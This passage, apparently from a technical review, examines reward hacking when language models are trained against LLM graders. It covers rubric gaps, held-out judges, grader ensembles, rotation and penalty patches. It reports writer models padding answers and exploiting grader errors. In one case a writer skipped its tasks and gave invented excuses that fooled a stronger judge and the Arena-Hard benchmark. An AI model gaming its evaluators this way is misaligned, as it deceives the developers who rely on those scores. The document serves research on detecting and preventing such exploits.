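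If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 50, and the panel unanimously rejects some with a total weight of 20, the rate is 40%. Requiring unanimity keeps the estimate low.

| Run | Agreement with the panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
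| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the rejected share is more informative than its level. At the first measurement, the panel already rejected 39% of the weight that GPT-4o-mini newly credited in medicine, although GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria before training. Borderline criteria probably switch between "met" and "not met" from one checkpoint to the next, which would put many mistakes among the new credits. But part of the rise could come from real improvements running out, which would make mistakes a larger share of the new credits.

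Training against GPT-4o-mini brought real gains at first. In medicine, the panel's score for the writer, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then levelled off and ended at 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test with physician-written rubrics, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper's text has a quarter, but its scores give 19%). The writer trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and kept nearly all of its gain. Writers with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained against GPT-4o-mini, showed about the same rise in the exploitation rate as the 7-billion one, so the problem wasn't confined to a small writer.

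The results for GPT-OSS-120B are less certain, because the panel may not be more accurate than this grader. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 judgements in each field, measuring agreement by macro-F1, where 100 is perfect. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80. When the panel rejected something that GPT-OSS-120B had credited, either could have been wrong, so we can't read 15–28% as the share of false progress. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76 in medicine and 75 in science, and the evidence against it also includes a rising rate and the decline on HealthBench. But each set-up had only one training run. OpenAI made both graders and one panel judge, so any blind spot these three models share would have lowered the measured rates.

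GPT-5.4 described each of 53,447 criteria that the graders had wrongly credited, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the grader had accepted part of a requirement as the whole. In 35%, it had credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29%, it had accepted something related to the requirement but different from it. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

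Graders could make similar mistakes when marking philosophy essays. A rubric may require an essay to state the strongest objection to its thesis and explain why the objection fails. A grader could give full credit for the objection alone, or for a reply to a weaker objection. A better judge using the same rubric has a good chance of noticing either mistake, because it can check whether the essay contains the required text.

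### What the rubric leaves out

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still prefer the worse answer if the rubric leaves out part of what makes answers good. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical writer trained against GPT-OSS-120B and compared its final answers with those of the starting model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained writer's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them. On 304 of the 432 prompts where both methods produced a majority winner, the panel preferred the trained writer's answer when using the rubric and the starting model's answer when judging without it.

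The judges without the rubrics also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. Only completeness rose:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained writer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including specified content. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or wander off the subject. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the writer met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell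 slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a writer with a more balanced rubric, so they present this explanation as plausible but unproven.

The size of the decline also depends on the instructions for the judges without the rubrics, which weren't neutral. These judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Their marks for factual correctness were also defined by the number of errors, so a long answer would score lower than a short one with the same proportion of false claims. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. Part of the fall in factual correctness may therefore be due to length.

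The result was also weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to errors and unwanted content. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 there, and the judges without the rubrics preferred the starting model on 57% of the prompts used in the comparison. The results show most clearly that the same judges can reverse their preference when their instructions change. It is less clear how much worse the trained writer's answers were.

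Training with the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. According to GPT-5.4 judging without the rubrics, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Changing the rubric as well as the judge

Essay rubrics usually reward inclusion too, giving credit for stating a thesis, defining terms and considering an objection. A writer can meet more of these criteria by adding definitions and objections, even if they weaken the argument. The bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument would meet a criterion that requires a specific premise and a reason for rejecting it. Any judge that applied this criterion correctly would give the critique credit, so changing only the judge would not reveal the problem.

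A developer can find the source of a gap by changing one thing at a time. If a different judge with the same rubric gives lower scores as training proceeds, the grader is probably crediting things that the essays don't contain. If the judge stops preferring the trained writer's essays when it no longer has the rubric, the rubric probably leaves out something important.

For the comparison without a rubric, the judge can read two essays on the same prompt, one by the trained writer and one by the starting model, and choose the one that gives better reasons for its conclusion. It should see each pair in both orders, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, since models may favour whichever text comes first. The developer should also try several wordings of the question, because a preference that changes with the wording reflects the wording more than the essays.

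Removing the rubric is more likely to expose padding and loss of focus than a false premise. No change to the rubric would have corrected Claude Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, since the model already had to rate correctness. The medical judges could also compare many claims with established facts, which judges of philosophy can't do. Judges of essays probably share the tendency to reward inclusion, but the percentages don't apply to them.

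### When the held-out judge is deceived

A held-out judge can also miss exploitation altogether. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the main example in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained writer models to follow general instructions, including requests for essays and creative writing, where no program can check the result.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader in the medical study, as their gold-standard judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, which ran from 0 to 9, and used these models as graders. Some graders gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, having learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's. The researchers trained three writers, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. During training, GPT-OSS-120B scored the writers' answers to 1,000 new prompts,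 but these scores didn't enter the reward.

With the graders that didn't reason, the two curves clearly diverged. Most writers eventually got the highest possible score from their grader, while their gold-standard scores rose and then fell. With larger graders, exploitation generally began later and gold-standard scores peaked higher, but every writer was severely exploiting its grader by the end.

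With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning graders, the gold-standard scores rose too, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then sharply. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 answers by one of the writers, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Its answers gave an invented excuse for not doing them, followed by text that presented this as the correct response. The gold-standard judge accepted the excuse and gave high marks, so a developer who looked only at the curves would have thought the training was a great success.

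The judge's instructions already included rules against such manipulation because the researchers had seen it in earlier trials. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The writer, based on the small Llama-3.1-8B, won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons, ranking above much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5, and scored 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another writer, whose reasoning grader compared answers in pairs, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts, also through deceptive answers. Changing the judge, the prompts and the scoring method all at once therefore didn't expose the exploit. Such broad success isn't inevitable, since the other two writers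 trained with single-answer scoring did much worse on the benchmark.

### Why the usual warning was missing

The graders' training probably explains much of why the usual warning, a gap between the grader's scores and the gold-standard judge's, was missing. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning graders without the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, the gap reappeared, with high scores from the grader and low ones from the gold-standard judge. Yet for the 4-billion-parameter grader, leaving out that reasoning barely changed agreement with the gold-standard judge on ordinary answers, which was 85.9 with it and 85.1 without it, where 100 is perfect. Agreement therefore did not reliably predict what would happen when the grader was used in training, and neither did accuracy for the fine-tuned grader that Lyu and colleagues tested.

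The graders may have learned the judge's mistakes by imitating its reasoning. An argument that fooled a grader would then have a good chance of fooling the judge too. Or imitation may have made the graders harder to fool, so that the writers could find only very strong tricks, which also worked on other models. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The writers' success against GPT-4.1 fits the second one better, because no grader had imitated GPT-4.1. However, OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, so the two may share weaknesses.

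A judge whose scores are left out of the reward still influences it indirectly if the judge supplied the grader's training examples, so it isn't independent. Before choosing a held-out judge, a developer should find out which models produced the grader's training data and rule them out. This can be difficult with commercial models, whose training data is rarely public.

Anyone who read a few of these answers would have noticed that the tasks weren't done, so developers should read samples even when both curves are rising. But reading samples works less well against a subtle exploit, such as one bad inference in a fluent essay, which in philosophy takes an expert to find.

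### Exploits that transfer between judges

Wang tested how often exploits learned with one grader also fool another. He took wrong mathematical solutions that had fooled his Qwen graders during training and had Llama-3.2-3B, a model from another family, score them. He measured the fooled fraction, where 1 means that Llama accepts every wrong answer.

For solutions that had fooled the weakest Qwen grader, with 1.5 billion parameters, the fraction was 0.05 for the smaller writer and −0.18 for the larger one. The Llama model was hardly more likely to accept the smaller writer's solutions than ordinary wrong ones, and less likely to accept the larger writer's. For solutions that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter graders, the fraction ranged from 0.07 to 0.36. Part of this apparent transfer isn't real, because the automatic check had misread some correct solutions collected from the 7-billion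 grader as wrong. According to Wang, Zhou experimented with a model that judged its own answers and also found errors that transferred to other model families.

If this pattern holds more widely, improving the grader could narrow the gap both by reducing exploitation and by making the remaining exploitation harder to detect. The gap is easy to see with a weak grader because it accepts many mistakes that another judge would catch. Once a stronger grader rejects those, the mistakes that remain are more likely to fool the held-out judge too. The evidence for this is thin, since Wang tested only one judge, on school mathematics, in an experiment that language-model agents carried out under his direction.

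Transfer could be more common in argumentative writing. Two models that solve a sum independently can check their results against the same correct number, but when they assess an objection to utilitarianism, both may rely on the same idea of what a good objection looks like, which they could have learned from similar texts. Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

A developer can test a held-out judge before relying on it. Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a grader so that researchers would know what a detection method should find. For essays, a developer could give the training grader a small bonus for confidently calling an argument circular, train a writer until it exploits the bonus, and check whether the held-out judge's score falls behind the grader's. If it doesn't, agreement between the two scores in the real run would be little evidence that the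 writer isn't exploiting the grader. Even a judge that detects this exploit might miss a subtler one.

### How selection uses up a judge

A judge stops being held out once its scores influence which model the developer keeps, even if those scores are never added to the reward. The developer might save the checkpoint that the judge scores highest, then use the judge to choose between two rubrics, and later to set the learning rate. Each choice favours models that the judge scores highly, including those it overrates.

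Suppose a developer has 20 equally good checkpoints, and the judge's average score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring checkpoint will score about 3.7 points too high on average. With only five checkpoints, the figure is 2.3. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Checkpoints from the same run usually have similar errors, so the overestimate will be smaller for them.

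*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines this problem in benchmarks, where developers may try many prompts or configurations and report the best result. Repeated selection invalidates the usual estimates of uncertainty. According to the paper, splitting the data in two doesn't by itself correct for this.

New essay prompts can remove the part of the winner's curse that comes from a lucky choice of prompts, but they can't remove a preference that the judge applies to every prompt, such as one for complex sentences. The gap is the grader's error minus the judge's, so selection that increases the judge's error narrows the gap. This makes overfitting look smaller even though the check has become less useful.

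Choosing checkpoints with a held-out judge overfits to that judge much more slowly than training on its scores does. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints uses very little information from the judge, whereas a reward affects the writing model at every step. A few choices may do little harm, but the overfitting grows with the number of options and the number of rounds, and developers easily lose count of both.

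The obvious precaution is to use one judge for selection and another for the final assessment. *RecurSE* (2026), which trains models to mark with rubrics, similarly chooses checkpoints on validation data without looking at four held-out benchmarks. It afterwards scores every checkpoint on those benchmarks to measure how much better the best checkpoint was than the one selected. If anyone then changes the selection method because of the result, the benchmarks are no longer held out.

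For essays, the final judge should differ from the selection judge in both model family and instructions. It should score only the writer the developer has already chosen and, for comparison, the starting model. If the result is bad and the developer resumes training to improve it, the final judge has become a selection judge, and the next assessment needs a new final judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose using the writer's own word probabilities to decide when to stop training, which would avoid using the judges for that decision.

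A judge kept out of the reward can still become outdated. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on older models' answers had trouble assessing answers from newer, stronger models. Their performance also dropped sharply on questions they hadn't seen in training. Retraining on newer answers helped considerably and caused little loss on older ones. A writer in training may likewise start producing essays unlike any the judge learned from. If the developer updates or replaces the judge, the new version has to rescore the saved essays from every earlier checkpoint, because otherwise a change of judge could look like a change in the writer.

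## Combining several graders into one reward

A held-out judge can detect that a writer has overfitted, but it doesn't change what the writer learns. To prevent overfitting, a developer can combine several graders, called an *ensemble*, into one reward, so that fooling one of them earns less. A judge that joins the ensemble is no longer held out, so the developer needs another one to check the result.

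### Rules for combining scores

The simplest rule is to average the graders' scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared it with two more cautious rules. One takes the minimum, the lowest score that any grader gives. The other penalises disagreement:

reward = mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

The coefficient λ sets the size of the penalty. In the hypothetical example below, five graders mark essays out of ten, λ is 0.5, and the weak essay deserves a 5.

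| Essay | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak essay | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weak essay with a trick that fools one grader | 10, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Weak essay with a trick that fools all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Good essay that one grader misreads | 4, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 6 |

None of the rules lowers the score of an essay that fools every grader. When a trick fools only one grader, averaging cuts its bonus from five marks to one, but GRPO can restore the bonus's full effect. If the other three essays in a group of four all score 5, an essay that scores 6 gets the same advantage, +1.73, as one that scores 10. Averaging helps when the other essays differ in quality, because those differences can outweigh a one-mark bonus.

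The minimum removes the bonus, and the penalty turns it into a loss. Both rules also lower the reward for the good essay that one grader misread, and the minimum ranks it below the weak essay. This could be a serious problem in philosophy, where graders may be most likely to misread an unfamiliar argument.

The minimum also works badly if the graders use the scale differently. A grader that is always two marks stricter than the others will set nearly every reward. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar problem in models trained on comparisons between answers. These models learn only the differences between scores, so each could add its own constant to every score for a prompt, which would make the minimum and the median meaningless. The researchers therefore trained the models to keep their scores near zero. With essay graders, a developer could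 standardise each grader's scores within the group before combining them.

When a rubric consists of separate yes-or-no criteria, as it did for Mahmoud and colleagues, the graders can vote on each one. Voting reduces mistakes that few graders make but amplifies those that most of them make. Suppose each of five graders wrongly credits a criterion 30% of the time, independently of the others. A majority then does so 16% of the time. If each grader is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time.

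### The limit set by shared errors

These percentages assume that the graders' errors are independent. For averaging, the effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose the errors of *k* graders all have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances between all ordered pairs, so

variance of the mean error = (1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/k]

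If the graders' errors are uncorrelated, averaging five graders reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single grader's. If the correlation *r* between each pair of graders' errors is 0.6, averaging five reduces the variance only to 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of a single grader's, and the standard deviation falls by 18%. Averaging fifty would reduce the variance to 0.608 of a single grader's, and no number of graders could bring it below 0.6.

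This is because each grader's error has a part that all the graders share, with variance rσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging partly cancels the individual parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. In this example, the shared part accounts for 60% of the error variance with one grader and 88% (0.6 ÷ 0.68) with the average of five.

Training reinforces whatever raises the average score. When five graders are averaged, an exploit that fools only one raises the reward a fifth as much as it would if that grader were used alone, so an exploit that fools all five becomes more likely to spread. An ensemble may therefore shift the writer to other exploits more than it reduces exploitation overall, as blocking a single exploit did in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

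The graders' errors may be more correlated during training than when measured beforehand on ordinary essays, because training moves the writer towards essays that the graders overrate together.

### Reward-model ensembles

The first ensembles for language-model training consisted of reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to give each answer a single score. Coste and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold standard to rank pairs of answers. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same rankings, each with a different random seed. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the rankings to imitate disagreement between human raters.

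They then selected the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. With reversed rankings, ensembles improved the gold-standard score by up to about 75% compared with a single reward model. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overfitting, but the plain average did. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overfitting but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented it, but most runs lasted only 3,000 steps, so the score might still decline in longer runs.

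Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether ensembles work better if their members have less in common. They pretrained five models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, producing 25 reward models per task and model size. This let them compare ensembles of models with different pretraining to ensembles of models that differed only in their fine-tuning.

All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, two models with different pretraining picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles benefited somewhat from this diversity. In one experiment with summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the starting model's in 85.3% of cases when a single model made the selection, 87.3% when the ensemble's members shared the same pretraining, and 90% when their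 pretraining differed. The aggregation rule made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

In reinforcement learning, some exploits worked even against the more diverse ensembles. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the assistant training data, but their share rose to roughly 50% when the writer trained against the ensemble, as it did with three of the individual reward models. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each writer roughly until its progress levelled off, so these results are better evidence about the plateau than Coste and colleagues' are. The share of lists levelled off no lower with the ensemble than with those three models alone.

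The two studies' results probably differ because their training rankings came from different sources. Coste and colleagues used rankings produced by their gold standard, with some reversed at random, so the small models had no consistent bias to learn from them. Eisenstein and colleagues mostly used human comparisons, which already slightly favoured some features, such as longer summaries. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can all learn and exaggerate the same preference.

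Later research reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three scoring components on one shared network did about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to save resources, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. There is no obvious reason to expect these methods to reduce shared errors, since the members have even more in common.

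### Panels of language-model graders in training

Graders from different companies differ in much more than a random seed, so combining them might solve this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tests this on school mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote the solutions, and four models from different families evaluated them: Qwen itself, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and a Mistral model. Each evaluator answered a question about the solution, and the reward was the average log probability they gave to "Yes".

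Averaging the logarithms of probabilities is more cautious than averaging the probabilities themselves, because one evaluator's firm rejection counts heavily. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.68, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. In the experiment, the reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, however, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The panel was not completely fixed, because one evaluator was the model in training, and all four were fairly small. Still, the experiment shows that drawing the panel from four model families doesn't by itself prevent exploitation.

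*EvoLM* (2026), which trains a language model together with the rubrics used to grade it, compared a single judge with panels of five small judges, combined in several ways, including averaging and majority voting. The final writer scored 69.3% with the single judge and between 66.2% and 67.7% with the panels. This doesn't show that panels are worse. The model that did the final scoring, Qwen3-1.7B, was also the single judge used in training, which probably favoured the single-judge writer. And on a separate test of how well the rubrics identified better answers, one way of combining the judges reached 50.4%, compared with about 44% for the single judge.

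Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label served as the correct answer. In the main test, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the panel is

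effective number = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r] = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

This is the reciprocal of the bracketed expression in the variance formula. With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

The majority vote of a panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Weighting the models' votes by their accuracy barely improved the result.

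Choosing models from different families helped little. The correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 on average for models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A held-out judge from another family is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

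Some of this correlation may come from doubtful labels. If the human majority chose a questionable reading, models that all preferred the other reading would appear to share an error. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent judges. Choosing one of three labels is much simpler than marking an essay, so the figure of 0.39 doesn't apply directly to essay grading.

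### How similar model graders are in philosophy

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) studied philosophical judgement, though they asked models to imitate philosophers, not to grade them. They collected the profiles of 277 professional philosophers, including each person's specialisms, interests and doctorate. Seven models, one of them a fine-tuned version of another, then answered 100 survey questions as each philosopher might, on subjects such as free will, the existence of God and personal identity.

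The models' simulated philosophers disagreed with one another much less than the real ones did. On a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the average variance per question was 0.062 among the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 in the models, so the real variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times as high. Shi and Haupt give 1.8 to 3.6 times on their project page, apparently because they select the answer options differently. On 10 of the 100 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher it answered for.

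The models also exaggerated the link between a philosopher's specialism and their opinions. In a larger survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to accept an Aristotelian account of practical reason. Among the philosophers the models simulated, the gap averaged 69 points and was statistically significant in all seven models.

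Part of the missing variety comes from the set-up. A short profile leaves many of a philosopher's views open, and the researchers set the models to give their most probable answer. If 60% of philosophers with the same profile accept a view and 40% reject it, a model that estimates these proportions correctly will still answer "accept" for all of them. This would reduce the variety and exaggerate the effect of specialism even if the model's estimates were perfect.

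The study doesn't provide a value of *r* for the formula, because it compares the answers one model gives for different people, while *r* concerns the errors different models make about the same essay. The exaggerated link in all seven models is more relevant, because it suggests that models from several companies have similar ideas of what a certain kind of philosopher would say. The survey didn't test whether the models also judge objections alike.

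A related warning comes from economics, where Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, compared 15 models with a panel of leading economists on 885 propositions. The models generally agreed with the direction of the expert consensus but did systematically worse where the experts were divided. Experts are also divided on most of the philosophical questions a developer would want essays about.

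A developer could estimate *r* more directly with Cooper and colleagues' expert-rated critiques. Each candidate grader would score the same critiques. The developer would then subtract each critique's average expert rating from the graders' scores and correlate the errors between graders. Mistakes by the experts would inflate the estimate, because the same expert rating enters every grader's error. If the experts' error is unrelated to the graders' errors and has a quarter of the variance of a grader's error, a true correlation of 0.4 appears as (0.4 + 0.25) ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.52. Having more experts rate each critique would reduce this distortion.

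### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between graders about an essay can be useful, because it suggests that at least one of them is wrong. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes a way to use disagreement during GRPO training with two graders. The method divides the difference between their ratings by the largest possible difference on the scale. If the result exceeds a threshold, the method replaces the essay's reward with the average reward of the uncontested essays in the group, which makes the essay's advantage zero.

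If the judges give an essay 9 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, their disagreement is (9 − 3) ÷ (10 − 1) = 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the essay has no direct effect on the writer. A simple average would have scored it 6, which neither judge gave. Unlike the variance penalty, this method doesn't push the writer away from contested essays. It therefore avoids discouraging a good argument that one judge misread, while also not teaching the writer a trick that fools only one judge.

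Kohli's results confirm that a panel's majority is less reliable when its members disagree. The majority was right on 91% of the pairs where all nine models agreed, but on only 63% of the others. Agreement was still much less reassuring than it would have been if the judges had erred independently, since unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time rather than about 0.02%.

A confident but bad argument may cause no disagreement among graders. The critique that blamed the wrong premise of the Aunt Dahlia argument is clear, focused and of a familiar type. If five graders all make Claude Opus 4's mistake and give it 0.9, the variance is zero, and neither the disagreement penalty nor the threshold has any effect. A good, original objection might receive very different marks from the same graders because they have seen few others like it. The penalty would then favour the bad critique over the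 good one.

Eisenstein and colleagues give a more general explanation. Ensembles estimate their uncertainty well for examples close to the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it for examples far from the graders' training data. Training can lead the writer to produce essays of this second kind, which all the graders confidently misjudge in the same way. A disagreement penalty adds to the pressure because it favors essays the graders agree on, even when the graders are wrong. If disagreement falls during training, the essays may have become clearly better, or the writer may have found errors the graders share.

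A rise in disagreement among graders can suggest that the writer is adapting to one grader's particular preferences. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a writer against one reward model, the reward models' rankings of its answers became less similar, especially between models with different pretraining. Experts can catch this kind of exploit by reading the essays that graders disagree about, but to find errors that all the graders share, they also have to read essays that every grader marked highly.

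## Replacing and retraining the grader during training

Graders in an ensemble can share errors, and if the ensemble never changes, the writer has the whole training run to find them. A developer can instead change the grader during training. Liu and colleagues found that their writers learned to deceive a stronger judge as well as their own graders, and they argue that judges probably need to be updated continually.

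Developers can change the grader during training in three ways. *Rotation* switches among several fixed graders. *Patching* corrects a known fault with a rule, a penalty or a change to the rubric. *Retraining* adjusts the grader's parameters using new examples, ideally the writer's newest high-scoring essays with fresh labels. These methods differ mainly in how much new information they add. Rotation adds nothing beyond the judgements the existing graders can already make. A patch adds one finding, that a certain pattern deserves less credit. Retraining can add a lot or nothing, depending on how informative the new labels are.

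### Rotating among fixed graders

If a developer draws one of five graders at random for each training step, each step changes the writer model's parameters slightly, and the changes add up. As long as the writer changes little over the steps needed to use every grader a few times, the total is close to what it would be if each grader contributed a fifth of every update. Rotation therefore acts like an ensemble of the five graders, and an exploit that fools all five still earns its full reward at every step. The writer can't tailor an essay to a known grader, but this doesn't change the result, because training doesn't depend on the writer predicting which grader will score the essay.

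Rotation differs from averaging in one respect, because GRPO standardises the scores separately at each step. If a trick raises an essay's score from 5 to 10 with only one of five graders, and the other essays in a group of four all score 5, averaging leaves the trick its full advantage of +1.73. With rotation, the trick has this advantage only when that one grader is in use, so its advantage averages 0.35 and it still spreads, but more slowly. If the other four graders instead give the essay a 4, its average score is 5.2 and its advantage with averaging is still +1.73, but with rotation its average advantage is −1.04. Rotation can therefore suppress a trick that most graders mark down, but it can also suppress a good objection that only one grader rewards.

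Slow rotation, such as changing graders every 200 steps, would give the writer time to exploit each grader in turn. In Haosen Wang's experiments with school mathematics, the larger writer began to exploit its grader after 17 to 45 steps. After each change, the writer would lose the exploits that the new grader marks down, but it would probably keep those that don't affect the new grader's scores.

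Yang and colleagues came close to a controlled test of fast rotation, but they rotated criteria instead of graders. At each step, they removed a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria from the reward, kept at least three, and scored all the answers to that prompt on the same remaining criteria. On science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score had fallen 21.5 points by step 600 with no criteria removed, 18.0 points with 30% removed, and 16.4 points with 50% removed. Removing criteria also raised the peak by about two points. In medicine, the average over the last 200 steps was 28.2% with no criteria removed, 29.2% with 30% removed, and 30.1% with 50% removed. The method made the decline smaller but didn't prevent it, and 600 steps are too few to show whether the score would eventually have fallen just as far.

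Near-duplicate criteria weaken this method much as shared errors weaken an ensemble. If two criteria both reward a tidy structure and the method removes each half the time, both are absent at only a quarter of the steps. Yang and colleagues improved the results further by grouping similar criteria and removing each group as a whole.

*AgentTune* (2026), which describes software for training models that use tools, instead picks the wording of the judge's instructions at random for each call. This could add noise in GRPO. If the developer scores each essay in a separate call, two essays in the same group may get different scores only because the instructions differed. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same criteria for the whole group.

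### Patching a known fault

When Lyu and colleagues rejected the first pattern a writer exploited, the writer soon switched to another. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues therefore tested a system that adds patches throughout training (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026). They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to reply to patients as a counsellor and, separately, to write short stories. The rewards came from models trained on human preferences.

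Every five steps, another language model, GLM 5.2, read 32 recent answers with their scores, looked for suspicious patterns among the rewarded ones, and added at most one penalty to a list. A smaller model checked every answer against the list, and the reward became

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The system dropped a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggered it.

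Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The reward model's scores kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks fell. Late in training, the average benchmark score for counselling was 3.84 with penalties and 3.39 without, and for stories it was 60.8 with penalties and 56.0 without. Penalties also raised the best scores reached during training, so they did more than postpone the decline. GLM 5.2 had both written the penalties and scored the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the writer trained with penalties, but another judge, Kimi K3, found a similar lead (4.05 against 3.59). Training lasted only 200 steps, and by then the scores with penalties had slipped slightly from their peaks, so it is unknown where they would settle.

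Much of the improvement in counselling was in style. The largest gain, 1.14 points, was on the part of the benchmark that measures whether replies sound natural and not formulaic. Clinical accuracy and competence rose by only 0.19. A developer who patched an essay grader this way could probably remove stock openings more easily than bad inferences.

For example, a penalty for alleging that a premise already contains the conclusion would have to apply only when the allegation is false. The model enforcing it would need to detect false allegations, which Claude Opus 4 failed to do in the Aunt Dahlia case. Patches therefore work best against exploits that a model can detect once someone has described them. They also come late, because Baldo and colleagues' system can only penalise patterns that already appear in the writer's answers.

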